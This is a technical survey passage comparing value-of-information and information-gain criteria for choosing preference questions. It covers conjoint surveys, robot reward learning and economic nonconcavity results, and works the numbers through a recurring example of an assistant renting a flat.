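Market researchers met a similar problem in conjoint surveys, which ask consumers to rate or choose between product descriptions and then estimate how much each feature is worth to them. Researchers usually judge a survey design by how precisely it estimates all these values together. Toubia and Hauser (2007) argue in *On Managerially Efficient Experimental Designs* that managers rarely act on the individual values. For example, an electronics manufacturer wants to know whether consumers value a feature more than the price it would charge, while a retailer that would introduce some changes to its shops in pairs cares most about combinations of features.

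In their method, the designer lists the quantities the managers will use, each a weighted sum of the unknown values, and writes the weights as a matrix M. If a survey would leave the values with covariance matrix Σ, the managers' quantities would have covariance matrix MΣMᵀ. The designer then looks for the survey that makes MΣMᵀ small.

Suppose a manufacturer will add a feature if it is worth more to consumers than the cost to them of the higher price. Only the difference between the two values matters:

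| | Survey 1 | Survey 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of each value | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Covariance between them | 0 | 0.3 |
| Determinant of Σ | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Variance of the difference | 0.4 | 0.2 |

For normally distributed beliefs, entropy in bits is half the log₂ of the covariance matrix's determinant, plus a constant. Survey 1 therefore gives about 0.40 bits more about the two values together, but survey 2 gives 0.5 bits more about their difference. A survey like the second might ask consumers to trade the feature directly against the price.

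Finding good surveys under the new criterion, which *On Managerially Efficient Experimental Designs* calls M-error, requires a separate search. Standard designs are balanced and orthogonal, so each level of a feature appears equally often and the features vary independently. In a technical appendix, Toubia and Hauser show that a design with the corresponding properties for the managers' quantities may still not minimise M-error.

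Variance doesn't depend on how close a decision is. If the feature is almost certainly worth far more than its price, estimating the difference more precisely won't change the manager's decision, but it lowers the variance as much as it would for a feature worth about the same as its price.

### Behaviours that would be costly to confuse

Robotics researchers often learn a reward function, which plays the part of the user's utility function, by showing a person two trajectories (recorded or simulated movements) and asking which is better. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, choose the two trajectories so that confusing them would be costly. Let w and w′ be two possible settings of the reward weights, with probabilities b(w) and b(w′), and let r(w, w′) be the regret if the true weights are w but the robot does what is best for w′. The rule finds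 the pair that maximises

b(w) · b(w′) · [r(w, w′) + r(w′, w)]

and asks the person to compare the best trajectory for w with the best trajectory for w′. For the original flats, the only pair is "quiet" and "commute", which scores 0.2 × 0.8 × (1 + 1) = 0.32, and the question is "A or B?".

The rule also handles the two floors correctly. There are now four types of user, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4. The pair of types that put the commute first but prefer different floors scores 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.0032. A pair of one "quiet" type and one "commute" type scores 0.1 × 0.4 × 2 = 0.08, so the assistant asks about A and B.

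*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) points out that the rule does not sum over possible answers, so it takes less computation than mutual information. But it needs the optimal trajectory for each setting of the weights, which Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues consider its main practical difficulty in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024). They also report that Wilde and colleagues found optimal trajectories faster with this rule than with mutual information.

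The score depends on how finely the designer describes users. Adding the floors cut the highest score from 0.32 to 0.08 but hardly changed the value of asking about A and B. If the belief is a sample of equally weighted users, the probabilities no longer affect the choice, and the rule picks the pair with the greatest regret, however rare that regret is. Suppose one user in a sample of 1,000 would find a houseboat 20 points better than flat A, and everyone else would find it 20 points worse. The rule chooses the question about the houseboat, which has an EVOI of 0.001 × 20 = 0.02 points, over "A or B?", which has an EVOI of 0.2.

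### What would reveal the difference in return

Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two behaviours being compared from the question the robot asks. They compare policies, which are complete rules for how to act, by their return, the total reward each should collect. They considered maximising information about which policy is optimal but saw two problems. A distribution over all possible policies is intractable, and knowing which policy is best matters little when the leading ones have similar returns.

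Their method, information directed reward learning, works as follows:

1. Draw reward functions at random from the current belief and find a good policy for each. These are the candidates.
2. Pick the two candidates π₁ and π₂ with the most uncertain difference in return, G(π₁) − G(π₂), as measured by entropy.
3. Ask the question whose answer gives the most information about that difference.
4. Update the belief and repeat. At the end, train a policy on the mean estimate of the reward.

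They illustrate it with a robot that collects food for a person in a small grid. The robot can move only four steps, walls block some paths, and it doesn't know how much the person likes each of four foods: a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn. It can ask for a rating of any food. Only two routes could be optimal. Both collect the cherry and skip the pear, so these foods cancel when the robot subtracts one route's return from the other's.

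If one route passes the apple and the other the corn, the difference is the apple's rating minus the corn's. Suppose the ratings are independent and each has a variance of 1. The difference then has a variance of 2. An exact rating of the apple lowers it to 1, and a rating of the corn lowers it to 0. Ratings of the cherry or the pear leave it at 2. Information gain about the reward function scores all four foods equally and may use four questions where two are enough. (If the robot could ask the person to compare the apple with the corn, one would do.)

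The larger experiments used simulated answers. In two of them, a robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, and it could ask for ratings of short clips of movement. The table shows the average regret of the final policy after 20 questions:

| Rule | Swimmer robot | Ant robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Expected improvement | 12.0 | 17.5 |
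| Information about the difference, candidates updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| The same, candidates updated once | 7.6 | 12 |

Choosing questions by information gain about the reward did no better than choosing them at random, because it spread the questions over the whole corridor. The new method started with clips near the start, where the robot's early policies kept it, and moved further along as the policies improved. It found better policies without necessarily learning a more accurate reward function overall. In a simpler driving task, where the questions compared whole trajectories, the new method did only slightly better than plain information gain.

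A full run took about 40 hours of computing time in each corridor, compared with two or three for the simpler rules. Updating the candidates only once cut this to about 20 hours for the swimmer and 10 for the ant, but lost much of the advantage.

The method depends on the form of the belief. Lindner and colleagues use normal distributions, whose entropy grows with their spread, so a large uncertain difference counts for more than a small one. With a finite number of possible values, a small difference can count for more. A difference of plus or minus 0.01 points, with each sign equally likely, has an entropy of 1 bit, while a difference of plus or minus 1 point, with probabilities of 20% and 80%, has an entropy of 0.722 bits.

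Even with normal distributions, variance doesn't indicate which policy is ahead. Suppose policy X has a known return of 0, Y has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and Z has a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 2. Z has about a 2% chance of being the best, so a large enough set of candidates will include it. The difference between Y and Z has the highest variance, at 1 + 4 = 5, and learning the return of Z removes 4 of the 5. The robot therefore asks about Z, which has an EVOI of 0.017, even though asking about Y would have an EVOI of 0.40.

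### Rewards that behave alike

A designer may want the learned reward to agree with the true one on more than the single best behaviour, for example on how it ranks a whole set of trajectories. Ellis and colleagues let the designer supply a measure f(w, w′) of how well two reward functions agree. Their rule picks the question that maximises

Σ p(y | q) · E[f(w, w′) | y, q]

where w and w′ are two independent draws from the posterior. When all the reward functions still in play agree under f, the robot has nothing left to ask, even if it is unsure about many of the weights. To avoid drawing new samples for every answer, the robot draws pairs from the current belief once and weights each pair by the probability that both members would give that answer. Ordinary information gain is the special case in which f is the log of the posterior probability of w.

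They tried three measures:

- **Log-likelihood.** Each reward function predicts the answers that the other would give to a set of comparisons.
- **EPIC distance.** This is an existing distance between reward functions that disregards differences which can't affect the optimal policy.
- **ρ-projection.** Each reward function turns a list of trajectories into probabilities, in proportion to e^(reward). The measure is the distance between the two lists of probabilities.

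The designer computes these on trajectories from the setting where the robot will work, even if the questions come from another setting. In a synthetic test, the weights applied to 15 features, 10 of which had a different distribution in the target setting. Across 50 simulated users, the log-likelihood and ρ-projection versions both clearly beat mutual information, and each did best on its own measure. In a second test, the questions were about the movements of one model of robotic arm feeding a patient, and the researchers scored the learned reward on a different model of arm. All three versions beat mutual information on all three measures.

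In their introduction, Ellis and colleagues claim to outperform the best earlier method "by up to 85%" in learning rewards that transfer to new domains. They don't connect this best-case figure to any one experiment or measure, and it doesn't mean 85% fewer questions or 85% less regret.

No choice of f turns this rule into EVOI, because the rule compares two random draws and never uses the Bayes-optimal choice. Suppose a designer sets f to minus the regret from acting on w when w′ is true. For two options with 1 point at stake, the expected regret between two draws is 2p(1 − p), which is the Brier entropy. In the furniture example, the question about working on a laptop lowers this expected regret by 0.005, and the question about napping on the sofa lowers it by 0.016. The rule therefore selects the nap question, even though its answer can't change which sofa the assistant buys and the laptop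 question is worth 0.04 points.

Ellis and colleagues follow the usual practice of choosing one question at a time. They note that this achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best plan's improvement if the expected agreement never falls and is adaptively submodular, which roughly means that a question contributes less the later the robot asks it. Common scoring rules for reward learning aren't adaptively submodular.

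The environment in which the robot asks also limits what it can learn. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that even unlimited feedback in one environment leaves some reward functions indistinguishable, because they lead to the same behaviour there. A different environment can separate them. The paper's algorithm picks a set of informative environments, then the feedback to give in each. The resulting rewards led to much lower regret in new environments than rewards learned from uniformly chosen feedback with the same feedback budget. The algorithm is for a teacher who already knows the right reward function, so a robot that has to ask can't use it as it stands, but the robot could still choose informative environments before choosing its questions.

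### Comparisons for training neural reward models

Developers of language models often collect human comparisons between pairs of texts, train a reward model to predict them, and use it to fine-tune the language model. The reward model is a large neural network, so computing a full probability distribution over its parameters is infeasible.

Lindner and colleagues show one way around this for simulated robots. They train a network on comparisons between clips, then fix all but its last layer and treat that layer's weights as the unknowns. They approximate the belief over these weights with a normal distribution, which is enough to compute both steps of their rule. They also keep three candidate policies and update them regularly instead of training new ones from scratch.

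On standard movement tasks with 1,400 simulated comparisons each, this method learned good policies faster on average than random questions or information gain about the reward. The results varied a good deal, though. The method did clearly better than the other rules on a one-legged hopping robot but worse than random questions on a running one. The candidate policies also supplied extra clips to ask about, and Lindner and colleagues suspect that much of the variation came from which clips were available. The method took about 80 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 20 for the other rules.

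With a language model, the candidates would be several fine-tuned versions, and the developer would ask for the comparisons that reveal most about which version writes the best answers. Each candidate requires another fine-tuning run, so this makes sense only where human judgements cost more than computation.

Ellis and colleagues tested their rule on text. They wanted a reward for writing quality that would work on a philosophy forum, but asked only about comments from a pet health forum, since people may find some kinds of text much easier to judge than others. The log-likelihood and ρ-projection versions again beat mutual information. This is modest evidence about real reward models, because the reward was a weighted sum of 11 features (such as reading ease and offensiveness), the answers came from 50 simulated users, and nobody trained a language model on the learned reward. They leave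 the extension to deep networks for future work.

### Regions that call for the same action

Another group of methods divides the possible values of θ into regions, one for each action, and stops asking when all the remaining values lie in one region. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) draws a line between every two values in different regions and weights it by the product of their probabilities. An answer cuts a line when it rules out the value at either end, and the system asks the question that is expected to cut the most weight. Because no lines are drawn inside a region, the system asks nothing more once all the users left should get the same flat.

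For flats A and B, the total weight is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and a truthful answer about quiet cuts all of it. But before the questioning ends, an irrelevant question can also score well. If there are eight equally likely kitchen values, an answer about the kitchen rules out seven of them and every line attached to them. The remaining weight is (0.2/8) × (0.8/8) = 0.0025, so the question cuts 0.1575. The question "Would you travel an extra half hour for a quiet street?" cuts only 0.088, although it is worth 0.1 points and the kitchen question is worth nothing.

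Recomputing the weights from the posterior after each answer fixes this fault. The kitchen answer then leaves the total at 0.16 and scores zero. But the original weights are adaptively submodular, which guarantees that choosing one question at a time comes close to the best plan. Recomputing the weights loses this guarantee.

Regions can also overlap. *Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making* (Javdani, Chen and colleagues, 2014) allows several actions to be acceptable for the same θ. If the assistant accepts any flat within 0.05 points of the best, either version of A is acceptable to everyone who puts the commute first, so the difference between the two floors no longer matters.

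Overlap makes it harder to know when to stop. Suppose one flat suits users 1 and 2, another suits 2 and 3, and a third suits 1 and 3. Each pair of users shares an acceptable flat, so there are no lines to cut, but no flat suits all three. Javdani and colleagues therefore use hyperedges, which link larger groups of values. They prove that their algorithm is competitive with the optimal policy, which is intractable to compute, and demonstrate it in learning from comparisons and with a robot arm that locates an object by touch.

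The designer has to decide how much loss is acceptable, and the method then treats all unacceptable losses alike. It is designed to reach one region in as few questions as possible. An assistant that can ask only one or two questions may not reach one, and might do better to resolve the uncertainty that could lead to the largest loss.

### Choosing the dilemma first

Cohn's method starts from the choice the system would most like the user to settle. Since no question with k answers beats the best comparison of k options, the system looks for that ideal question first, whether or not the user could answer it:

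1. Find the k options for which "which of these do you prefer?" has the highest EVOI.
2. Among the questions the system can ask, choose the one that leaves the least expected entropy about how the user would answer the ideal question.

Only the first step requires solving the decision problem, so adding questions to the list doesn't increase that work. A version that needs less computation builds the set of k options one at a time, and for a choice between two options it always finds a question with at least 75% of the highest possible EVOI. The second step has a guarantee like the one for best-option entropy. If a question leaves H nats of expected entropy about the ideal answer, its EVOI is at most (1 − e^(−H)) · R below that of the ideal question.

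In Cohn's example of the six homes, the ideal question compares the two best candidates, but the system can't ask about them. The method instead asks the user to compare the two unaffordable homes, because the answer reveals exactly how the user would compare the best two.

Cohn tested the method on the Boston housing data, with 300 simulated users for each setting. The system could recommend any of 15 homes and ask the user to compare two homes from a separate list. When he drew both lists at random, the method came closer than any other shortcut to an exhaustive search for the highest EVOI. It did so even though the ideal question was worth 0.9 on average, well above the best question the system could ask. Best-option entropy did nearly as well when the list of homes to ask about was short but fell behind as the list grew. The gap widened when that list came from the homes the system could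 recommend, since the system could then often ask something close to the ideal question.

Cohn also designed a case to make the method fail, adding two risky homes whose value depended on only two features. One home scored −20 and 10 on them, and the other 10 and −20. With an average weight of 1 on each feature, both had an expected value of −10, but either could be excellent for a user with unusual tastes. The ideal question was therefore a comparison of the two risky homes. Cohn then shrank these two features in the homes the system could ask about, so the answers revealed little about them. When the features were below 30% of their normal size, the method did worse than best-option entropy. At zero, it did no better than random questions, because it still selected questions aimed at a dilemma that no available question could settle.

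Choosing questions by entropy caused further losses when the questions were somewhat more informative. The questions with the highest EVOI had one less likely answer that could show that a risky home was right for the user. Cohn's method selected questions whose two answers each reduced the entropy moderately, often not enough to change the recommendation. When the features were at 20% of their size or more, the highest-EVOI question led to a risky home about a third of the time, while the question selected by Cohn's method did so about a fifth of the time.

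A system can check for this trouble by comparing the EVOI of the chosen question with that of the ideal one. If it is far lower, the system can instead use a quickly computed uncertainty score to make a shortlist and then compute EVOI exactly for the questions on it. Cohn tested this approach on simulated driving and found that it gave a better trade-off between computing time and EVOI than either score alone. The shortlist still has to be long enough to include the lopsided questions, which an uncertainty score tends to rank low.

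## When information gain is the better guide

The rules in the last section are meant to approximate the EVOI of a single question without the full computation. But a useful question may have an EVOI of zero because its value depends on later questions, or because the options it would help with are not on the list yet.

### When no single answer is enough

Go back to flats A and B, with the probability of "quiet" at 0.2, and suppose the user's answer about quiet and commuting is right only 70% of the time:

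- p("quiet") = 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38
- after "quiet", the probability that B is better is 0.14 / 0.38 = 0.368
- after "commute", it is 0.06 / 0.62 = 0.097

Both posteriors are below 0.5, so the assistant rents A whatever the user says. The EVOI is zero, although the EIG is 0.958 − 0.881 = 0.077 bits.

Suppose the assistant can ask two such questions, with independent errors. Both answers are "quiet" with probability 0.2 × 0.49 + 0.8 × 0.09 = 0.17, and the probability that B is better is then 0.098 / 0.17 = 0.576. The assistant then switches to B, so the pair of questions is worth 0.098 − 0.072 = 0.026 points. An assistant that scores one question at a time misses this gain because it stops before asking the first. If it did ask and the answer was "quiet", the second question would have an EVOI of 0.068 points.

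Errors in the user's answers have to be at least roughly independent. A user who misjudges their own priorities will probably do so again if the assistant repeats the question word for word. The second question should ask about the same preference in a different way, for example by asking how well the user sleeps with traffic outside.

If the answer is right with probability a, from 0.5 upward, the EVOI of one question is a − 0.8 or zero, whichever is higher:

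| Accuracy of the answer | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIG (bits) | 0 | 0.019 | 0.077 | 0.182 | 0.358 | 0.722 |
| EVOI (points) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

*More Nonconcavities in Information Processing Functions* describes the same shape in general. When the answer probabilities change linearly, the value is piecewise linear, with a kink wherever one of the answers starts to lead to a different action.

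A plateau like this can occur without noise. Boutilier constructs a case with seven outcomes and seven options. Six of the outcomes are arranged in a ring, and the user likes two neighbouring ones, but the system doesn't know which two. The user's utility is between 0.9 and 1 for those two and between 0 and 0.1 for the other four. Each of six risky options leads to one of two neighbouring outcomes with equal probability. The seventh option is safe and always gives a utility between 0.7 and 0.8.

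The safe option starts with an expected utility of 0.75, and each risky one with 0.35. If the system learns that the user likes outcome 1, two pairs are still possible. The best risky option is then worth 0.95 for one pair and 0.5 for the other, an average of 0.725, which is just below the safe option's 0.75. No question about one outcome can change the choice, so under the one-question rule the system recommends the safe option without asking anything. Yet at most three truthful answers would identify the pair and raise the expected utility to 0.95, and Boutilier's penalty is only 0.02 per question.

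The system could get off this plateau by asking users to compare two options directly. If it asks "would you rather have risky option 1 or the safe one?", one user in six picks the risky option and gains 0.2 on average, so the EVOI is 0.033, which is above the penalty. When every question has an EVOI of zero, it is therefore worth checking whether the system can ask for a direct comparison before planning a long sequence of questions. This doesn't help with the flats, where the question is already a comparison and the problem is that users answer it unreliably.

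### Why a little information is often worth nothing

Economists know this effect from a theorem that Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz published in 1984. It gives conditions under which the first small amount of information has zero marginal value. Under those conditions, someone who pays for information by the unit won't buy a small quantity of it.

Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, restate the theorem and its conditions. Let t be the amount of information, with t = 0 meaning none. The original version assumes a finite number of states and possible answers, and also that:

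1. The probability of each answer in each state changes smoothly with t near zero.
2. There is a best way of responding to the answers that changes continuously as t approaches zero, where it becomes a single action, a₀, whatever the answer.

With hardly any information, the decision maker takes a₀ or something very close to it after every answer. Raising t slightly moves probability from some answers to others within each state, but the probabilities still add up to 1 and a₀ gives the same utility in that state after every answer, so its expected utility doesn't change. Any gain from adjusting the action is too small to affect the marginal value at zero.

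For the flats, t could be the accuracy above 50%. Both conditions hold, because A stays strictly ahead.

Chade and Schlee show how the result can fail. If two actions tie at the prior, a slight shift in belief makes one better than the other. If the probability of "quiet" is 0.5 instead of 0.2, the 70% question is worth 0.2 points, and even a 51% answer is worth something.

It can also fail when an answer is rare but conclusive. Suppose 16% of people who put quiet first have moved out of a flat because of noise, and nobody else has. Asking whether someone has done this gives 0.077 bits, the same as the 70% question, but is worth 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.032 points. Halving the 16% would only halve the value.

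So the plateau depends on the question as well as on how much information it gives. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, makes this precise. He measures the amount of information by the expected movement of the belief, a family of measures that includes EIG, and compares two ways of choosing what to learn:

- If the decision maker gets the most useful information of each amount, value is concave in the amount (each addition is worth no more than the one before), and even the first small amount is worth something.
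- If the decision maker gets the least useful information of each amount, then for almost every prior the value is zero up to some positive amount. This assumes finitely many states and undominated actions.

The wasted amount can be large. The earlier question "Would you like a quiet street?" wasted 0.322 bits in this way.

In *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, De Lara and Gilotte (2007) give a condition for zero marginal value that depends only on the answers, not on the decision maker's preferences. A designer could therefore check some families of questions for zero marginal value before knowing what the decision will be.

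### Asking the same thing several times

Frazier and Powell (2010), in *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information*, study how to find the best of several alternatives by measuring them repeatedly. The value of repeatedly measuring one alternative isn't always concave, so early measurements can add less than later ones. Frazier and Powell prove that this value is "eventually concave", meaning that returns diminish once each alternative has been measured enough times.

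The flats show the slow start. This table gives the value of asking several 70% questions about quiet, with independent errors, before choosing:

| Number of questions | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value (points) | 0 | 0.026 | 0.047 | 0.063 | 0.081 | 0.092 | 0.106 |
| Value per question | 0 | 0.0130 | 0.0157 | 0.0158 | 0.0162 | 0.0154 | 0.0152 |

One remedy is to score a block of questions by its average value per question. *Additional readings on optimal learning and the knowledge gradient* reports that the one-measurement rule can learn poorly when the first few measurements add little value, and that Frazier and Powell's rule, KG(*), does well in such cases by maximising the average. For the flats, KG(*) would score the question about quiet at 0.0162, the average over a block of five.

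This takes little compute, but a fixed block of questions can't adapt to the answers. If the assistant plans two questions and the first answer is "commute", the second can't change the choice, so the assistant should stop. By stopping early in such cases, it asks 1.38 questions on average and still gains 0.026 points, or 0.0188 per question. With a penalty of 0.015 per question, always asking both questions loses 0.004 points overall, while stopping early gains 0.005.

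Frazier and Powell also find that when there are many identical alternatives, it is often better to ignore some of them completely than to spread the measurements evenly. Suppose the assistant can rent A or one of four other flats. Each of the four is 1 point better than A with probability 0.2 and 1 point worse otherwise, independently of the rest. The assistant has four questions, each 70% reliable and each about one flat:

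- One question about each flat is worth 0, because no single answer can make any of them look better than A.
- Two questions about each of two flats are worth 0.048 points.
- Four questions about one flat are worth 0.063 points.
- Choosing each question by EIG is worth 0.097 points.

EIG does well here because it leads the assistant to follow up favourable answers and move on after unfavourable ones. A question about a new flat gives 0.077 bits. Another question about the same flat gives 0.111 bits after a favourable answer, but only 0.042 bits after an unfavourable one. No other plan for four questions does better. Under the one-question EVOI rule, all four questions have a value of zero, so the assistant rents A.

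The example favors EIG because everything the assistant doesn't know concerns which flat to rent. It also assumes that the questions are equally reliable and the stakes are equal. Under those conditions, the assistant keeps learning when it chooses questions by EIG, while EVOI remains zero.

Some decisions have no plateau. In *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy*, Wang and Powell (2016) prove a bound on how well the one-measurement rule does with a limited number of measurements. They assume that the value of information is submodular (roughly, that it has diminishing returns) and show that this holds for two alternatives in their setting. Having only two options doesn't guarantee diminishing returns, because two 70% answers about A and B are worth more than twice as much as one.

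Bikhchandani and Mamer (2013), in *Decreasing Marginal Value of Information Under Symmetric Loss*, look for diminishing returns to information by restricting the loss function, and they use a quadratic loss. But Chade and Schlee construct a problem with a simple quadratic payoff in which each observation is worth more than the last. A designer who wants to rely on diminishing returns should check that they hold for the actual questions and options.

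### Looking further ahead

The full remedy is to score each question by the value of the best plan that starts with it, as Boutilier's POMDP model of the whole conversation does. In the example with the ring of outcomes, the resulting system asks a series of questions, while the one-question rule asks none.

Most of the computing time goes into preparation. For that example, the training times Boutilier reports add up to nearly eight hours on a 2002 computer. In a smaller example, choosing the next question after training took a few hundredths of a second. The approximation was also rough. The system generally asked few questions, but it often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions, and in the ring example it sometimes kept asking about an outcome after it knew enough to choose.

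Cohn and colleagues reduce the planning to an easier problem. A plan of n questions with k answers each can end in kⁿ different ways, so it can be no more useful than a single question with kⁿ answers. They had already shown that the best such question asks which of kⁿ options the user prefers. The system finds a good set of kⁿ options, then splits the comparison into questions that each ask which group of options contains the user's favourite.

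With 100 options and three yes/no questions, the set has eight members. Checking every possible set takes on the order of 10¹⁷ belief updates, while building the set one option at a time takes about 6,400 and guarantees at least 63% of the best plan's EVOI. However, the method needs truthful answers, so it doesn't cover the 70% question. Cohn and colleagues also warn that people would struggle to answer these questions unless the groups are familiar categories, such as "flats in the centre" and "flats in the suburbs".

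Sometimes a question is worth asking just because the assistant knows more information is coming. *Free Information Acquisition* (2023) points out that someone who expects free information later has a reason to acquire a small amount now that would otherwise be worthless. Asking the user one question is worth nothing by itself, but it is worth the full 0.026 points if the user's sister is going to give her own independent opinion, also 70% reliable.

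A remedy that takes less computation is to rank questions by EVOI and use information gain only when they all score zero. This works for the four flats above. But if the assistant can also ask about the kitchen that A and B share, the tie-break picks that question, because it yields 3 bits and the question about quiet yields only 0.077. The assistant should instead break ties by information about which option is best, which is 0.077 bits for the question about quiet and zero for the one about the kitchen.

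Adding the two scores together requires deciding how much a bit of information counts relative to a unit of reward. In *Active Inference with People*, Gautheron, Jacoby and Harrison (2026) choose each trial in an experiment by the sum of its EIG and its expected reward. The reward comes from the trial itself, so this term isn't EVOI. Their method identified the best of several treatments up to three times as accurately as a fixed design. They present the sum as a heuristic for when there is no time to plan ahead, and say that planning generally does better.

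In the flats example, the sum could be EVOI plus λ points per bit of information gain. A truthfully answered question about quiet then scores 0.2 + 0.722λ, and the question about the kitchen scores 3λ. The question about quiet, which is the useful one, ranks first only if λ is below about 0.088.

### How information gain can waste every question

Switching to EIG when EVOI is zero doesn't guarantee progress. In Boutilier's ring example, a truthful answer to "do you like outcome 1?" gives 0.918 bits, because a third of users would say yes. The utility of the safe option is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.8, so asking whether it is above 0.75 gives 1 bit, and EIG ranks that question higher. If the answer is yes, asking whether it is above 0.775 gives another bit, as does each further halving of the range for as long as the user can answer.

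Questions about the other outcomes also give 1 bit at certain thresholds, so the system's choice of questions depends on how it breaks ties. But it could easily spend them all on the safe option. Ten questions would measure that option's utility to within 0.0001, and the system would still recommend it without having learned which two outcomes the user likes. The one-question EVOI rule makes the same recommendation without asking any questions.

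A system that plans ahead has the same problem if it plans for the wrong goal. *Preference Construction* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) searches for the sequence of comparisons that gives the largest total reduction in uncertainty about the person's preferences. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which spends most of its effort on the sequences that look promising so far. This avoids shortsighted choices of questions, but the target is the whole preference model, so an assistant with only A and B to choose from could still plan a thorough set of questions about kitchens.

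### When the options are not known yet

Wang and colleagues want the whole model because they set out to describe a person's preferences comprehensively. An assistant may also need the whole model if it must ask its questions before it knows the options, or if it will reuse the answers for many choices.

EVOI can handle this if the designer can say which choices might come up. Let S be a set of options that the assistant might face, with probability π(S). Then

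average EVOI(q) = Σ π(S) · EVOI(q, S)

where EVOI(q, S) is the ordinary EVOI with S as the options. Boutilier calls the extension of his method to several decision scenarios straightforward. The formula assumes that the assistant will see the options before it chooses. If it will use the answers for several choices, it adds up their EVOIs instead, but the user has to answer only once.

Take the kitchen that A and B share, which is equally likely to be worth any whole number of points from 0 to 7. Suppose a third flat, F, may come on the market before the assistant signs. It has no such kitchen but is cheap, and it is worth 3 points to the user in any case. With F available:

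- before the question: EU(A) = 3.5, EU(B) = 2.9 and EU(F) = 3, so the assistant would rent A
- after the answer: if the kitchen is worth 0, 1 or 2 points, the assistant switches to F and gains 3, 2 or 1 points
- EVOI = (3 + 2 + 1) / 8 = 0.75 points

| Question (truthful answer) | EIG (bits) | EVOI with A and B only | EVOI with F too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet or commute? | 0.722 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Worth of the kitchen | 3 | 0 | 0.75 |
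| Favourite football club | 4 | 0 | 0 |

If F appears with probability π, the kitchen question has an average EVOI of 0.75π, which is higher than that of the question about quiet once π is above about 0.27. The two rules then rank these two questions in the same order. They still disagree about the football club question, which EIG ranks first even though the club is irrelevant to every flat that could come up.

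A simple reply to this argument is that one can wait and ask about the kitchen if F appears. Asking early makes sense only when the user won't be available later, or when the delay would hurt the user, for instance because someone else would take the flat. Waiting also avoids relying on old answers, since preferences can change.

Even a very wide range of future choices doesn't turn average EVOI into EIG. Suppose each future choice is between two flats that differ only in that one has the kitchen and costs c points more, with c equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 7. If the expected worth of the kitchen is m, the better flat is worth m − c more than the plain one, or zero more if m − c is negative. The average of this over c is m²/14. The expected rise in m² from any question about the kitchen equals the expected fall in variance, so the question's average EVOI is that fall divided by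 14.

Compare two yes/no questions under this measure:

- "Is the kitchen worth 4 points or more?" lowers the variance from 5.25 to 1.25, so its average EVOI is 4/14 = 0.286 points.
- "Is the kitchen worth an odd number of points?" lowers it only from 5.25 to 5, so its average EVOI is 0.25/14 = 0.018 points.

Both questions have an EIG of 1 bit. Entropy ignores how close two values are, so a question that separates 3 from 4 but not 3 from 7 still gets full credit. A designer would need the particular mixture of threshold decisions described earlier to recover Shannon entropy exactly.

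Averaging a question's value over possible sets of future options gives a ranking closer to EIG's when the options differ in most of the attributes in θ, the trade-offs between them could fall anywhere in the range of the belief, and the stakes are similar. EIG is then a reasonable substitute if the designer can't calculate the average. If the designer can name even a few likely sets of options, the average is safer because it gives no value to questions that can't affect the choice, such as those about football clubs.

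Sometimes the goal is only to describe a person, and no later choice depends on the description. Gautheron and colleagues tried their method on a test of people's ability, where reward plays no part and the method's score reduces to expected information gain (EIG). The method needed 30–40% fewer trials than a conventional test. This is close to the use Lindley had in mind for EIG.

### Errors in the options, the utilities and the prior

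EVOI also needs more inputs than EIG, and each of them can be wrong. If the designer forgets flat F, the assistant scores the kitchen question at zero when it is worth 0.75 points. If the designer lists F after someone else has rented it, the assistant scores the question at 0.75 points when it is worth zero. EIG stays at 3 bits in both cases, so these errors don't affect it, but it also doesn't help the assistant find the question's true value to the decision.

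The utility scale is harder to check. A user's choices can show that they prefer B to A, but not whether they care more about it than another user would. The assistant has to assume how these strengths of preference compare when it averages over "quiet" and "commute" users. Boutilier notes that such averaging requires "calibration assumptions", and suggests that anyone uneasy about this could treat utility as expected money.

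The assumption can matter a great deal. Keep the 70% question and the 1-point loss for users who put the commute first, and vary how much better B is for users who put quiet first:

| B's lead for "quiet" users (points) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVOI (points) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0 |
| EIG (bits) | 0.077 | 0.077 | 0.077 | 0.077 | 0.077 |

If a designer is unsure of the lead and the assistant won't learn it before choosing, the lead belongs in θ with the other unknowns. When leads of 1, 4 and 10 are equally likely and unrelated to the answer, the average lead is 5 and the EVOI is 0.26 points. Treating the three leads as separate scenarios and averaging their EVOIs would give 0.107 points, but this assumes the assistant learns the true lead before choosing.

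Both rules depend on the prior, though EIG usually changes more gradually as the prior changes. If 40% of users put quiet first instead of 20%, the EIG of the 70% question rises from 0.077 to 0.114 bits, while its EVOI rises from 0 to 0.10 points. Neither rule can correct a prior that excludes the truth. If the assistant is certain that nobody is allergic to cats, a question about allergies scores zero on both.

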